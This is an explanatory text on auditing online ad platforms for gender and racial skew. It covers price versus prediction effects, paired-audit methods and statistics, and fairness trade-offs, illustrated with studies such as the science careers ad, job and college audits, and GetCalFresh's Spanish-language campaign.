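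According to Lambrecht and Tucker's figures, men were about 46% of Facebook's US users at the time. The cheapest campaigns reached a higher share of men than that, and the largest came close to 46%, as we would expect if prices skewed delivery.

The experiment shows that the budget alone can change who sees an ad, since nothing else differed between the copies. It doesn't prove that prices were the reason. Ali and colleagues usually had Facebook optimize for link clicks, and a larger budget may also extend an ad's delivery beyond the people the platform predicts are most likely to click.

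Suppose everyone costs the same to reach, and the platform ranks an audience of 1,000 people, 460 of them men, by their predicted chance of clicking. If 60 of the top 100 are men, a campaign with the budget to reach only those 100 delivers 60% of its ads to men. If 200 of the top 400 are men, a campaign that reaches those 400 delivers 50% to men, and one that reaches everyone delivers 46%. Men's share falls as the budget rises, even though women cost no more to reach than men.

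A larger budget also brings in clicks faster, which gives the software more evidence for revising its predictions. Ali and colleagues found in other experiments that an ad's content can strongly affect who sees it, so predictions do affect delivery on Facebook.

The size of the audience is a problem for both explanations. Even at $1 per thousand impressions, $50 buys only 50,000, a tiny fraction of what Facebook's US users see in a day, so the campaign should not run out of men who are cheap to reach or of likely clickers. Perhaps the software bids higher from the start when it has more to spend, and so wins more of the auctions in which rivals bid high for women. That would still be a price effect, but outsiders can't see the bids to check. Repeating the experiment with impressions as the goal would at least remove click predictions as a possible cause.

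### Later studies of skewed delivery

The closest thing to a replication of the careers campaign gave a different result. Cecere, Jean and colleagues (*STEM and teens*, 2018) advertised a French computer science school to pupils aged 16 to 19 at 101 high schools. They spent up to €2 a day per school for two weeks in March 2017 and bid for impressions instead of clicks. The ads ran on Facebook, according to the article *Social media* in I'MTech, a research institute's magazine.

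For each school, age group and day, the ad averaged 213 impressions among girls and 241 among boys. It reached about 47 of each, so the difference came from repeat showings. Boys who saw the ad were shown it 4.8 times on average, and girls 4.0 times. In Lambrecht and Tucker's campaign, by contrast, the ad reached fewer women than men, but the women it reached saw it more often.

Cecere and colleagues paid nearly the same to reach girls (€0.395 per thousand impressions) as boys (€0.389). They concluded that the software was biased and that prices were not responsible. As in the careers campaign, similar averages don't rule out prices as the cause of the skew.

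Even so, one would expect prices to have little effect on delivery to teenagers, because Lambrecht and Tucker's suggested-bid data show no significant premium for girls aged 13 to 17. The equal reach in France is consistent with that expectation. The difference in repeat showings needs another explanation, and Cecere and colleagues suggest that the software may have reproduced a stereotype about girls and technology.

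They also tested whether different wording would narrow the gap. At about half the schools, the ad gave the graduates' average salary "for women", and at the others it gave the same salary without mentioning women. The ad that mentioned women was shown less often to both sexes and did not significantly narrow the gap. Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic bias?*, later reported on two field tests in which messages about gender tended to reduce the skew but again made the ads less visible overall.

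More recent campaigns have also skewed towards men, though their results don't identify the cause. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of social media comments, ran 72 ads to US users on Meta's platforms. Men were 52.3% of the users reached but 46.8% of Meta's adult advertising audience in the country. The ads also disproportionately reached people aged 25 to 44, who made up 57.3% of those reached but 43.6% of the audience.

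*Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 110,000 Facebook and Instagram ads from the 2024 European Parliament elections. Men accounted for 54.1% of the views, counting each person once per ad. Among ads that did not target either sex, men's share was about 3 percentage points higher for populist parties than for other parties, which widened the gap between men's and women's shares by 6.2 points. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for ad content, age targeting and competition on the platform.

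The direction of the skew also depended on the party. In Sweden, the audience was 71% male for far-right ads and 56% female for far-left ads. A general premium for reaching women cannot explain opposite skews in the same country. The parties may have differed in their budgets or timing, but the pattern suggests that predictions about who would respond played a large part. Prices may therefore account for only some of the skew, even where women cost more to reach.

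### What it costs to reach different groups

The widest comparison of prices by sex comes from Mehrjoo, Cuevas and Cuevas, in *Online advertisement in a pink-colored market*. They collected Facebook's estimates of winning bids for audiences in 187 countries, with 43 samples over time. Women were more expensive to reach than men in 79% of the audiences, by a median of 14%. In highly developed countries they were more expensive in 98%, and the median premium appears to have been about 30%. It was about 5% in less developed countries, and some countries in the Middle East and Africa had none. In some industries the premium reached 64%.

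These figures support the claim that women usually cost more to reach on Facebook, but they also complicate the price explanation of the careers ad. If the premium is much larger in rich countries, the gap in reach should have been larger there too, yet Lambrecht and Tucker found no significant difference by national income. The two studies used data from different times, and the website raised its bids in some rich countries, which may have hidden a difference.

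Like the suggested bids, the figures from Mehrjoo and colleagues are Facebook's estimates. Campaigns that each target one group can show what advertisers actually pay, and they reveal price differences better than the averages from a mixed campaign. In the earlier example, rivals' bids ran from 0 to 1 cent for group A and from 0 to 2 cents for group B, and a single $14 campaign paid the same average price for both. If the buyer gave each group its own $7 budget, it would pay an average of about 0.19 cents for A and 0.26 cents for B, because the separate budget forces it to keep bidding in the more expensive group.

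Gentzkow, Shapiro and colleagues (2024), in *Pricing Power in Advertising Markets*, examined prices paid for US Facebook ads and found that advertisers paid the most to reach the oldest users. On television, advertisers pay more for younger audiences. Gentzkow and colleagues argue that the pattern differs between the two media because repeating an ad to the same person adds little, so advertisers pay more for people they have few other chances to reach. Older people watch the most television and use social media the least. Ali Yurukoglu, one of the researchers, calls this a "supply story" in *Why advertisers pay more to reach viewers who watch less*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

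Stronger demand from advertisers is a likelier reason than scarcity for women costing more to reach on Facebook. Lambrecht and Tucker report that women use the site more actively than men, which should make them cheaper to reach. Women also cost more per impression in the gender-targeted ads that Corpus and Koenecke ran on Google Search for a state agency in early 2025. But men had clicked more in the agency's earlier campaign, which was optimized for clicks, so prices may not have been the only cause of that campaign's skew.

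Prices by race are harder to measure, because Facebook's reports break down delivery by age, gender and region but not by race. Ali and colleagues inferred race from the region where Facebook delivered each ad. They used North Carolina's voter records to build audiences in which all the white voters lived in one set of regions and all the Black voters in another. About 10% of delivery fell outside those regions. Swapping the regions in a second audience helps to rule out local differences. An advertiser could use the same design to compare what it pays to reach each group.

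### Running the test on another campaign

Suppose a college wants to know whether prices skew who sees its ads for evening classes. It could run copies of one ad at $5, $20 and $80 a day, with at least three copies at each budget. The copies should have the same targeting, goal and dates. If possible, the college should divide its audience at random among the copies so that they don't compete with one another.

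The copies should use automated bidding without a bid cap or cost target, since either limit could stop the larger campaigns from bidding high enough to reach the more expensive group. The college should also check that each copy spends its budget, because an $80 campaign that spends only $20 doesn't test the effect of a larger budget. An advertiser with a fixed maximum bid should vary that bid instead of the budget.

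Before starting, the college needs a benchmark, such as the platform's estimate of how many men and women are in the chosen audience. It should then record reach and impressions for each group. It needs to reach about 2,300 people at each budget to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in men's share from 50% to 45% at the 99% confidence level that Ali and colleagues used. Results will also vary among copies with the same budget, so a difference between budgets means little unless it is clearly larger than that variation.

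The table interprets the results for a group whose share starts below its benchmark, except in the last row.

| As the budget rises, the group's share of reach | What it could mean | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Rises towards the benchmark | A price effect, or a campaign running out of the likeliest clickers | Repeat the test with impressions as the goal |
| Stays equally far below | A prediction effect, or rival bids that are higher by the same proportion throughout | Compare prices in separate campaigns for each group, where the rules allow |
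| Rises past the benchmark | Rival bids for the group that are bunched just above what the small campaigns could pay | Add budgets in between |
| Falls further below | A small supply of cheap impressions in that group, or predictions that change as clicks come in | Compare the first day with later days |
| Matches the benchmark at every budget | No skew, or a higher price offset by a higher click rate | Compare the groups' click rates |

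If the group's share still rises with the budget when the goal is impressions, predictions about clicks are no longer a plausible cause. Predictions could still affect the ad's quality score, so this result makes a price effect more likely but doesn't prove it. If the share no longer rises, the platform's search for clicks probably caused the original rise.

The test would be misleading for US housing, job or credit ads on Meta, because the Variance Reduction System adjusts their delivery. For other ads, the college could repeat the test when shops are advertising heavily, such as before Christmas, and again when they are not. If shops' bids for women cause the skew, it should widen in the busy period and narrow afterwards, as long as people's interest in evening classes stays about the same.

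## Separating the effect of prices from the platform's predictions

The college's budget test runs the same ad with different budgets. In a *paired audit*, the auditor instead runs two different ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and compares who sees them. Both ads face the same rivals, so if one reaches a much higher share of men, the difference must come from how the platform treats the two ads.

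### How a paired audit works

Suppose the college suspects that Facebook treats the ad for its evening welding class as an ad for men. It pairs the welding ad with one for a bookkeeping class and gives both the same audience, goal, daily budget and schedule. Once Facebook has approved both ads, the college starts them together. By the end of the day, each ad has reached 1,000 people. Men make up 60% of those who saw the welding ad and 54% of those who saw the bookkeeping ad.

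Both figures are above half, but more men may have been online that day, or shops may have been bidding high to reach women. Either would push both ads towards men, so only the gap of six percentage points counts as evidence about the platform. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applies the same rule to race, so its method records no skew if two ads each reach an audience that is 60% Black.

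The gap could still be chance. Auditors check this with a standard test for the difference between two proportions:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are men's shares of the audiences for the two ads, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people reached, and p is men's share of both audiences combined. For the college, the numerator is 0.06 and the denominator is about 0.022, so Z is 2.7. Ali and colleagues call a gap significant when Z is at least 2.576, the threshold for 99% confidence, so the college's gap is significant by their standard.

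Ali and colleagues also put a 99% confidence interval around each ad's result, using this formula with z = 2.576:

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The interval runs from 56.0% to 63.9% for the welding ad and from 49.9% to 58.0% for the bookkeeping ad. The two intervals overlap even though the gap is significant, so overlapping intervals don't show that two ads reached the same mix of people. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer here but fails for very lopsided audiences. If 98 of 100 viewers were men, it would put the upper limit at nearly 102%.

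Ali and colleagues compared delivery by race using their North Carolina audiences, in which a viewer's race can be inferred from the viewer's region. One audience combined 400,000 white voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham areas with 400,000 Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and two other areas.

A second, "flipped" audience swapped the areas that Black and white people were drawn from. Suppose an ad is more popular around Charlotte with people of every race, so that 60% of its viewers come from there. It appears to reach 60% Black viewers in the first audience, where the people from Charlotte are Black, but only 40% in the flipped one, where they are white. A real racial skew would favor the same race in both audiences.

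### Changing the ad and nothing else

Ali and colleagues ran an ad about bodybuilding alongside one about cosmetics. The bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% men on average, and the cosmetics ad's audience was over 90% women.

To find out which part of the ads mattered, the researchers reduced the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads to a link and a blank picture. Men's share was then 48% for bodybuilding and 40% for cosmetics. Restoring the headline and text changed little, but restoring the picture took men's share to 91% for bodybuilding and 5% for cosmetics.

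The skew was there from the start of each run, before many people could have responded. In another run, the researchers swapped the two pictures after about six and a half hours. Within an hour the proportions of men and women had reversed, although neither group's click rate had noticeably changed. Facebook's software seemed to base delivery on the pictures themselves.

Ali and colleagues confirmed this with pictures that people could not see. They made 98% transparent copies of five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women. On Facebook the copies looked like blank white squares, but the files still held the image data. Among all US users, men made up about 58% of the audience for ads with the masculine pictures and about 44% for ads with the feminine pictures. The effects of the invisible copies and the visible originals did not differ significantly, so viewers'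 reactions to the pictures cannot explain the gap.

These ads used reach as their goal because Facebook adjusted the contrast under the website traffic goal, which made the hidden pictures visible. Choosing reach therefore does not switch off the platform's predictions, which limits what the college can learn by repeating its budget test with impressions as the goal.

The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job. They made five versions of each ad, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people, and ran them all for 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy. The users who saw the ads for lumber jobs were 90% men and 72% white. Viewers were 85% women for the supermarket cashier ads, 75% Black for the taxi driver ads, and over 65% women and over 75% Black for the janitor ads.

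Eleven jobs make 55 pairs, and with that many comparisons some gaps would look significant by chance. Ali and colleagues therefore lowered the accepted false-alarm rate for each pair from 1% to about 0.02%, and most of the gaps remained significant. The audiences for housing ads also varied, from 51% Black for one property type to over 72% for another.

Changing the budget had moved men's share by about ten percentage points, while changing the advertised job moved it from about 15% to 90%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the platform's predictions, because the researchers picked jobs with strong stereotypes, but it suggests that an ad's content can matter much more than its budget.

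### Jobs that need the same skills

More men than women have worked in forestry, so a platform could argue that its lumber ads went to the people best qualified. US law lets employers prefer some candidates based on genuine job requirements. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) addresses this defence by pairing employers who wanted similar skills but whose workforces differed in gender balance.

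For delivery drivers, the researchers paired Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, with Instacart, where more than half were women. They also paired Netflix, where women held 35% of technical jobs, with Nvidia, where women made up 19% of all employees. For sales staff, they paired a car dealer with a jeweller. If Facebook or LinkedIn judged people only by their qualifications, the two ads in each pair should have reached similar shares of women.

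The researchers ran each pair three times in February 2021, with a budget of $50 per ad. The table shows how many of the three runs had a significant gap at 95% confidence. *Conversions* means that the advertiser asked the platform to show the ad to people likely to act on it, for example by applying.

| Job | Employers | Facebook, conversions | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
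| Delivery driver | Domino's and Instacart | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia and Netflix | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive and Reeds Jewelers | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, ads from employers with more women reached more women. The gaps were smaller when the advertiser's goal was reach, which suggests that Facebook's predictions about who would apply caused some but not all of the skew.

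The single LinkedIn result barely passed the threshold. If LinkedIn had no skew, nine tests at this level would still give at least one false alarm about 37% of the time. But the tests could also have missed a modest skew, because the ads got few impressions and LinkedIn withheld the location of many viewers, which the researchers needed to infer viewers' sex. In the one set of runs for which Imana and colleagues give full counts, a gap had to be about six to eight percentage points to count as significant.

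The education audit applied the same idea to race. Black students make up 25% of students at US for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. Imana and colleagues paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also admitted most applicants and offered online degrees. They ran ads for the colleges on Meta between April 2023 and April 2024, targeting audiences of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters.

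When the ads used plain pictures of a campus or logo, Black users made up a larger share of the audience for the for-profit college's ad than for the public college's ad in all six comparisons, and the gap was significant in five. The researchers then used pictures from the colleges' own ads, which more often showed Black faces for the for-profit colleges and white faces for the public ones. With these pictures, the gap in one comparison grew from 7 to 11 percentage points. Ads for three more private universities, which had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment, showed the same pattern. Black users made up 52% of the audience for DeVry University's ad and 44% for Colorado State's.

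Ads for two different colleges can never match as closely as two copies of one ad. Some Black users may already have known about Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, and Facebook may have predicted their interest correctly. The audit shows that Facebook's choices produced the gap, whether or not the predictions behind them were accurate.

Audits of this kind have begun to influence regulators. The campaign group Global Witness advertised real job listings on Facebook with neutral pictures and wording, and found that men and women saw different jobs. In *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 Anadolu Ajansı interview, a lawyer from the women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann said the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had since ruled that Meta's delivery of job ads discriminates by sex.

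### What a pair conceals about prices

A paired audit cancels out the effect of prices, so it cannot measure that effect. In the earlier example with groups A and B, rivals bid 0.2 cents more for B, and a $14 campaign delivered a third of its impressions to B. If an audit runs two such ads, and the platform predicts that both groups will respond equally to each ad, both ads deliver a third of their impressions to B. The audit finds no gap between the ads, although prices have cut B's share from a half to a third.

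Prices can also widen a gap that predictions create. Suppose the platform now predicts that members of B are half as likely as members of A to click on the second ad. That ad delivers 9% of its impressions to B, 24 percentage points less than the first ad. If rivals had bid equally for both groups, the ads would have delivered 50% and 33% to B, a gap of 17 points. An auditor who sees the 24-point gap can attribute its existence to the platform's predictions, but 7 of those points come from rivals' unequal bids.

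Comparing the two ads also can't reveal a prediction that harms both equally. If Facebook underestimated women's interest in all software jobs, the Nvidia and Netflix ads would both have reached too few women, but the gap between them would not have shown the problem.

Predictions affect prices too, since an ad with a higher predicted response can win with a lower bid. In *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) measured this with US political ads. They showed the same audience of conservatives ads for Donald Trump and for Bernie Sanders, a left-wing candidate, with reach as the goal. They also ran a neutral political ad.

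| Ad | Audience | People reached on the first day | Cost per 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Conservatives | 7,588 | $10.98 |
| Sanders | Conservatives | 4,772 | $15.39 |
| Neutral | Conservatives | 6,584 | $12.65 |
| Neutral | Liberals | 6,822 | $12.07 |

Reaching conservatives cost 40% more for the Sanders ad than for the Trump ad. Rivals' bids can't explain the difference, because both ads faced the same rivals. The researchers also made neutral-looking ads whose links showed a page from a candidate's website only to Facebook's software, not to viewers. The differences in price and delivery persisted, so they came at least partly from Facebook's own assessment of the content.

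The neutral ad offers a rough way to separate the two effects. It cost 5% more to show to conservatives than to liberals, and that gap is a better guide to differences in rivals' demand than the cost of either candidate's ad. The method is rough because Facebook may also have predicted different responses to the neutral ad from the two groups, and because the prices cover only auctions the ad won.

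### Prices or predictions in the careers campaign

Lambrecht and Tucker ran their science careers ad without a second ad beside it, so their data can't separate a price effect from a prediction effect. Women clicked on the ad at a higher rate than men, but Facebook could still have underrated their interest from the start. The ads with invisible pictures show that Facebook rated ads before it had any clicks to learn from.

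Each country's clicks alone were too few for the software to correct such a mistake as they came in. The campaign received 7,077 clicks across 191 countries, or about 37 per country, split almost evenly between men and women. Detecting that women's click rate was 27% higher would take far more. The software could have found the difference by pooling the countries, but nobody outside Facebook knows whether it did.

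Later researchers have sometimes been more confident about the cause than Lambrecht and Tucker were. Corpus and Koenecke cite the careers ad as showing that competition for women caused the skew. Prices probably did contribute, since Facebook's price estimates were often higher for women than for men, but no one knows by how much. To measure this, someone would have to run the careers ad beside a neutral ad at several budgets. If both ads missed women to the same extent and both gaps closed as the budgets rose, prices would be the better explanation. If only the careers ad missed women, the better explanation would be the platform's predictions.

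### Audits without a pair

Paired audits need ads that the auditor controls, and they cost money (nearly $5,000 for the 2021 job audit). Researchers studying other people's campaigns have to compare ads that ran with different audiences, budgets and dates, then adjust for the differences.

Bär and colleagues did this for the 2024 European elections. In Germany, men's share of populist ad views was 21.3 percentage points above women's, while in Estonia it was 9.9 points below. Their statistical model explained only about a quarter of the variation between ads. The populist ads' extra skew towards men remained after its adjustments, but that doesn't prove the platform caused it. A party that uploaded a list of mostly male supporters as its audience could produce the same pattern. Adjusting for content may also hide some of the prediction effect, since Facebook's predictions depend on content.

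However, the study covers many thousands of ads that real parties paid for, whereas a paired audit covers a few that researchers invented or copied. The regression is better evidence that voters saw skewed advertising, although paired audits are better evidence of what caused the skew.

Corpus and Koenecke's audit of a state agency's Google Search campaign compared the ad's delivery with the state's population, which is half female, without using a second ad or a regression. It found that the ad went disproportionately to men. The agency could see from this that it had missed its aim, but not whether prices, predictions or women's search habits were responsible.

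### How an audit can mislead

The two ads in a pair may compete with each other. If the welding ad wins most of the men, the bookkeeping ad is left with more of the women, and the gap looks wider than it would if each ad ran alone. An auditor can test for this by splitting the audience at random so that nobody is eligible for both ads. If the gap shrinks, the ads were competing. Ali and colleagues found similar skews with and without separate audiences, so competition between the paired ads probably had little effect on their results.

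Time of day matters if one ad starts late or runs out of money early. A gap that comes mostly from hours when only one ad was running is a sign of this problem, which can be fixed by comparing only the hours when both ads ran. Running several pairs of ads on the same people is also a problem because the platform may learn from the first pair who tends to respond. Imana and colleagues therefore used fresh sections of the voter file for most repeats.

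Uploading a balanced list doesn't guarantee a balanced audience. When Imana and colleagues used paired ads to test Meta's Variance Reduction System, they uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters, but the people Meta matched to accounts were about 43% Black and 57% white. If they had tested one ad against a 50% benchmark, this imbalance would have looked like skewed delivery. In a paired audit, both ads have the same unbalanced audience, so the comparison between them is still valid.

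Wrong race labels do more damage to an audit. Few US states record race in their voter files, so auditors in other states may have to guess it from surnames and addresses. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) tested a common method of guessing on 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was known. When any guess that was at least 50% likely was accepted, about half the people labelled Black were not Black, and about 14% of those labelled white were Black.

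Suppose the first ad in a pair reaches 8.7% of Black users and 11.3% of everyone else, while the second reaches 10% of each group. With correct labels and groups of equal size, Black users make up 43.5% of the first ad's viewers and 50% of the second's, a gap of 6.5 percentage points. With the error rates above, the measured gap is about 2.2 points. If each ad reached 2,000 people, Z would fall from about 4 to 1.4, and the auditor would wrongly report no significant skew.

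Imana and colleagues prove that such errors can shrink a measured skew but cannot create one, provided that the platform's behaviour depends on people's true race. They propose estimating the error rates from data where race is known and using them to recover the true gap. In simulations, this correction detected skews that the uncorrected test missed. But it magnifies chance variation along with the gap, roughly threefold in this example, and their significance test doesn't account for the added variation. The corrected figure is a better estimate of the skew's size, but it shouldn't be treated as stronger evidence that a skew exists. A larger audience or stricter labels would be a sounder way to strengthen a weak result.

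LinkedIn hides a county when two or fewer of an ad's viewers live there, so in one run Imana and colleagues could identify 241 impressions for the Domino's ad as men's and 233 as women's, but not the other 332. Women received 49% of the identified impressions and could have received anywhere from 29% to 70% of the total. The Instacart ad had a similar proportion of missing locations, which makes the comparison between the two ads more reliable than either figure alone.

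Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and Corpus and Koenecke warn that the unknown users are not a random sample. They are more likely to have a small online footprint, which is associated with low income, or to be non-binary. If the share of unknown users differs between two ads, the gap measured among labelled users may differ from the real one.

The table lists the patterns an auditor may see and what usually causes them.

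| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Two ads run together reach different mixes of people, in the original and the flipped audience | Prediction effect, perhaps widened by prices | Repeat with the pictures swapped |
| Both ads miss the same group to the same extent | Prices, who was online, an unbalanced audience, or a prediction that affects both ads | Raise both budgets, and add a neutral ad |
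| The gap appears before the ads have many clicks | A prediction based on the ad's content | Change the picture during the run |
| The gap starts small and grows as clicks come in | Predictions that the platform updates from people's responses | Compare the groups' click rates |
| The gap narrows when the goal changes from conversions to reach | Predictions about who will act on the ad caused part of it | See how much of the gap remains |
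| A group costs more to reach for one ad than for the other | The platform predicts a weaker response to that ad | Compare both with a neutral ad |
| A group costs more to reach for every ad, including a neutral one | Price effect | Repeat when rivals are advertising less |
| The apparent racial skew reverses in the flipped audience | Regional differences | Average the two results |
| The gap shrinks when the ads have separate random audiences | The ads were competing with each other | Keep the audiences separate |
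| The gap widens when the auditor keeps only people with more certain labels | Wrong labels were hiding part of the skew | Use recorded labels or a larger audience |
| The result depends on how the auditor counts people without labels | Missing labels | Report the full range of possible shares |

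## Choosing what the campaign should equalise

An advertiser has to decide what result it wants before it can correct a skew. Calling the campaign "neutral" doesn't specify one, because a campaign can treat two groups almost equally by one measure and very unequally by another. In the $14 example, group A got 67% of the impressions but 57% of the spending, because its impressions were cheaper.

### What to count

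With the same $14 and the same rival bids, the buyer could equalise spending or impressions instead of maximising total impressions.

| What the buyer does with $14 | A impressions | B impressions | B's share of impressions | B's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the most impressions | 4,000 | 2,000 | 33% | 43% |
| Spends $7 on each group | 3,740 | 2,240 | 37% | 50% |
| Delivers equal impressions | 2,870 | 2,870 | 50% | 71% |

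An even split of the money is easy to promise and check, but it removes only a small part of the skew in impressions. Spending is useful to control but a poor measure of what each group receives, because the money goes to the platform and the groups receive only the ads it buys. For example, Gelauff and colleagues design algorithms that assume a platform can keep spending in proportion across groups, but their aim is fairness in conversions, such as sign-ups for a civic process.

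Reach is a better measure than impressions when people need to see an ad only once to learn about a vacancy. If they need several reminders before they act, impressions matter too.

A campaign can be skewed when measured by impressions but balanced when measured by clicks. Women got 44% of the impressions in the science careers campaign but 50% of the clicks. That result suits an advertiser that wants equal numbers of male and female visitors to its website, but not one that wants as many women as men to hear about science careers. A target of equal clicks also means, oddly, that the more interest a group shows, the fewer of its members need to see the ad.

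Conversions are closer to what most advertisers want, but they depend on much more than the ad. Suppose Spanish speakers click on an ad as often as English speakers but then give up because the application form is only in English. Buying more impressions among Spanish speakers could equalise applications, but translating the form would probably be cheaper and would also help the Spanish speakers who had already clicked.

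The word "conversion" also needs a definition. For the state agency that Corpus and Koenecke worked with, a conversion was a second click, on certain links within the agency's website. Elsewhere it can mean a completed application or a sale.

### Choosing a benchmark

The agency's ads offered information and grants to people starting or running small businesses. It wanted delivery to match the state's population, which is half female. Corpus and Koenecke cite Census Bureau figures showing that women owned only 39% of US businesses in 2023. If the agency had used existing business owners as its benchmark, an audience of 39% women would have counted as parity. That would have built the ownership gap into the campaign's target, when the agency was trying to avoid widening the gap.

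Comparing delivery with the ad's audience is the best way to judge what the platform did, because the platform can deliver only to people who use it. But this benchmark ignores anyone missing from the audience. If people over 65 are 20% of a town's adults but 10% of a platform's users, an ad's delivery can match its audience exactly and still reach older residents at half the rate of the town as a whole. Changing the bids may not fix that, so the advertiser may need to use another platform, or posters and radio.

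A third choice is to match the mix of viewers to the mix of people who qualify. If nine in ten licensed nurses in an area are women, a hospital recruiting licensed nurses has no reason to want half its viewers to be men. But for the apprentice electricians, the right comparison is with everyone who could apply rather than the people already in the trade, because an apprenticeship trains people who aren't electricians yet.

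### Whether a skew caused by prices is unfair

One view is that such a skew is the ordinary result of legitimate demand. A shop bids more for women because women who click are more likely to buy, which suggests that many of them are glad to see its ads. A slot holds only one ad, so showing a woman the job ad means not showing her the shop's. The employer gets more viewers for its money by buying the cheaper impressions, and nobody involved has preferred men for the job. Equalising impressions in the $14 example would take about 1,130 from group A to give group B another 870. People in group A could fairly object to hearing about fewer jobs because shops want to reach somebody else.

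This defence is flawed because bids measure what an impression is worth to advertisers, not to the person who sees the ad. Suppose a shop values showing a woman its ad at 1 cent, and an employer values showing her a job ad at 0.8 cents. If the small chance of a better job is worth another 2 cents to her, and the shop's ad is worth almost nothing to her, the job ad would do more good, but the shop would still win the auction. Lambrecht and Tucker similarly argue that the distribution of information depends on the return on advertising across all industries, not on how desirable it is that people receive it.

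Others would call the skew a harm whatever its cause. A woman who never sees a vacancy loses the same chance whether the platform stereotyped her or a shop outbid the employer, and she can't complain about an ad she doesn't know exists. High prices may also cause harm that stereotypes don't. Stereotyped predictions lead the platform to show women fewer ads for mechanic jobs but more for preschool teaching jobs, whereas high rival bids make both kinds of ad harder to deliver to women. Because every employer faces the same rivals, women's losses on one job ad aren't offset by gains on another.

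This argument applies only to ads that people benefit from seeing. For harmful ads, such as the predatory loans Lambrecht and Tucker mention, a high price protects the group that rival advertisers want to reach. It is also uncertain how much harm skewed delivery does, because studies have counted viewers and clicks rather than the jobs people missed.

A middle position is to accept the skew for most goods but not for jobs, housing and credit. Someone who misses an ad for a job or a flat may not get a second chance, as they soon would with an ad for shoes. Correcting only these ads also limits the cost to a small part of the market. This is the most workable of the three views, but the usual legal categories are too narrow. Corpus and Koenecke note that US anti-discrimination law doesn't cover skewed delivery of ads for public services, although a family that misses one can lose its food benefits.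 A better test is whether people who miss the ad lose something important that they are unlikely to hear about elsewhere.

### Food-benefit ads that cost more in Spanish

GetCalFresh, an online service run by the non-profit Code for America, helps Californians apply for food benefits in English or Spanish. It finds many of its applicants through Google search ads. *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023) examined GetCalFresh's advertising in San Diego County, where the service budgeted about $400 a day. About 23% of adults below the poverty line there speak mainly Spanish, but Spanish speakers made up only about 7% of the applicants the ads brought in.

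The researchers ran one campaign on English keywords and another on Spanish keywords, shown only to people whose Google settings were in Spanish. The two campaigns alternated in four-hour blocks so that they would not bid against each other. When Google's software was set to maximise conversions, an application through the Spanish campaign cost on average 3.8 times as much as one through the English campaign. When it was set to a target cost per application, the ratio was 1.4.

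Koenecke and colleagues attribute the difference to supply and demand but could not confirm this. Fewer people may search for these terms in Spanish, Google may score Spanish ads inaccurately, or it may set its minimum prices too high where no one else is bidding. The study is good evidence that one group can cost more to enrol than another, but weaker evidence that rivals' bids cause the difference.

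GetCalFresh had to choose between getting more applicants and getting a more representative group. The next table shows daily applicants under the costlier bidding method. The 42% row, calculated from the study's figures, gives the split that would match the 23% benchmark.

| Share of budget for the Spanish campaign | English-speaking applicants | Spanish-speaking applicants | Total | Spanish speakers' share |
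|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

Parity would bring in about four more Spanish speakers and twelve fewer English speakers a day. That is roughly three English speakers lost for each Spanish speaker gained, although the study describes this as its six-to-one case.

The researchers then asked Americans which result they preferred. They recruited Democrats and Republicans online, and 1,532 people passed the attention and comprehension checks. Each person saw one version of the trade-off, with six possible allocations, and chose between every pair of them.

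In the six-to-one version, an estimated 27% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans preferred the allocation with the most applicants. In a three-to-one version, the figures were 26% and 46%. Koenecke and colleagues conclude that most people in both parties would give up some efficiency to enrol more Spanish speakers.

That isn't majority support for parity, because five of the six allocations gave up some efficiency and several stopped short of 23%. When people could choose only between the most applicants and parity, about 58% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats in the six-to-one version chose the most applicants. The wording also mattered. When asked whether to help one Spanish speaker or several English speakers, most people in both parties chose the English speakers. Koenecke and colleagues reply that an agency is choosing a policy for thousands of people, so comparing whole allocations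 is closer to its real decision. That is fair, but an agency relying on such a survey should still expect the answer to depend on how it asks.

It should also consider whom it surveys. The researchers lacked the money to run the survey in Spanish or to target food benefit recipients, who have the most to gain or lose. GetCalFresh has since adjusted its Google budget to roughly match the parity benchmark.

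### Who should pay for the correction

GetCalFresh had a fixed budget, so the correction meant that some people missed out. With a larger budget, the advertiser can pay for the correction instead. In each row of this table, groups A and B receive equal impressions, and the last two columns compare the result with the original $14 campaign.

| Impressions for each group | Cost | Change for A | Change for B |
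|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $8 | −2,000 | 0 |
| 2,870 | $14 | −1,130 | +870 |
| 3,000 | $15 | −1,000 | +1,000 |
| 4,000 | $24 | 0 | +2,000 |

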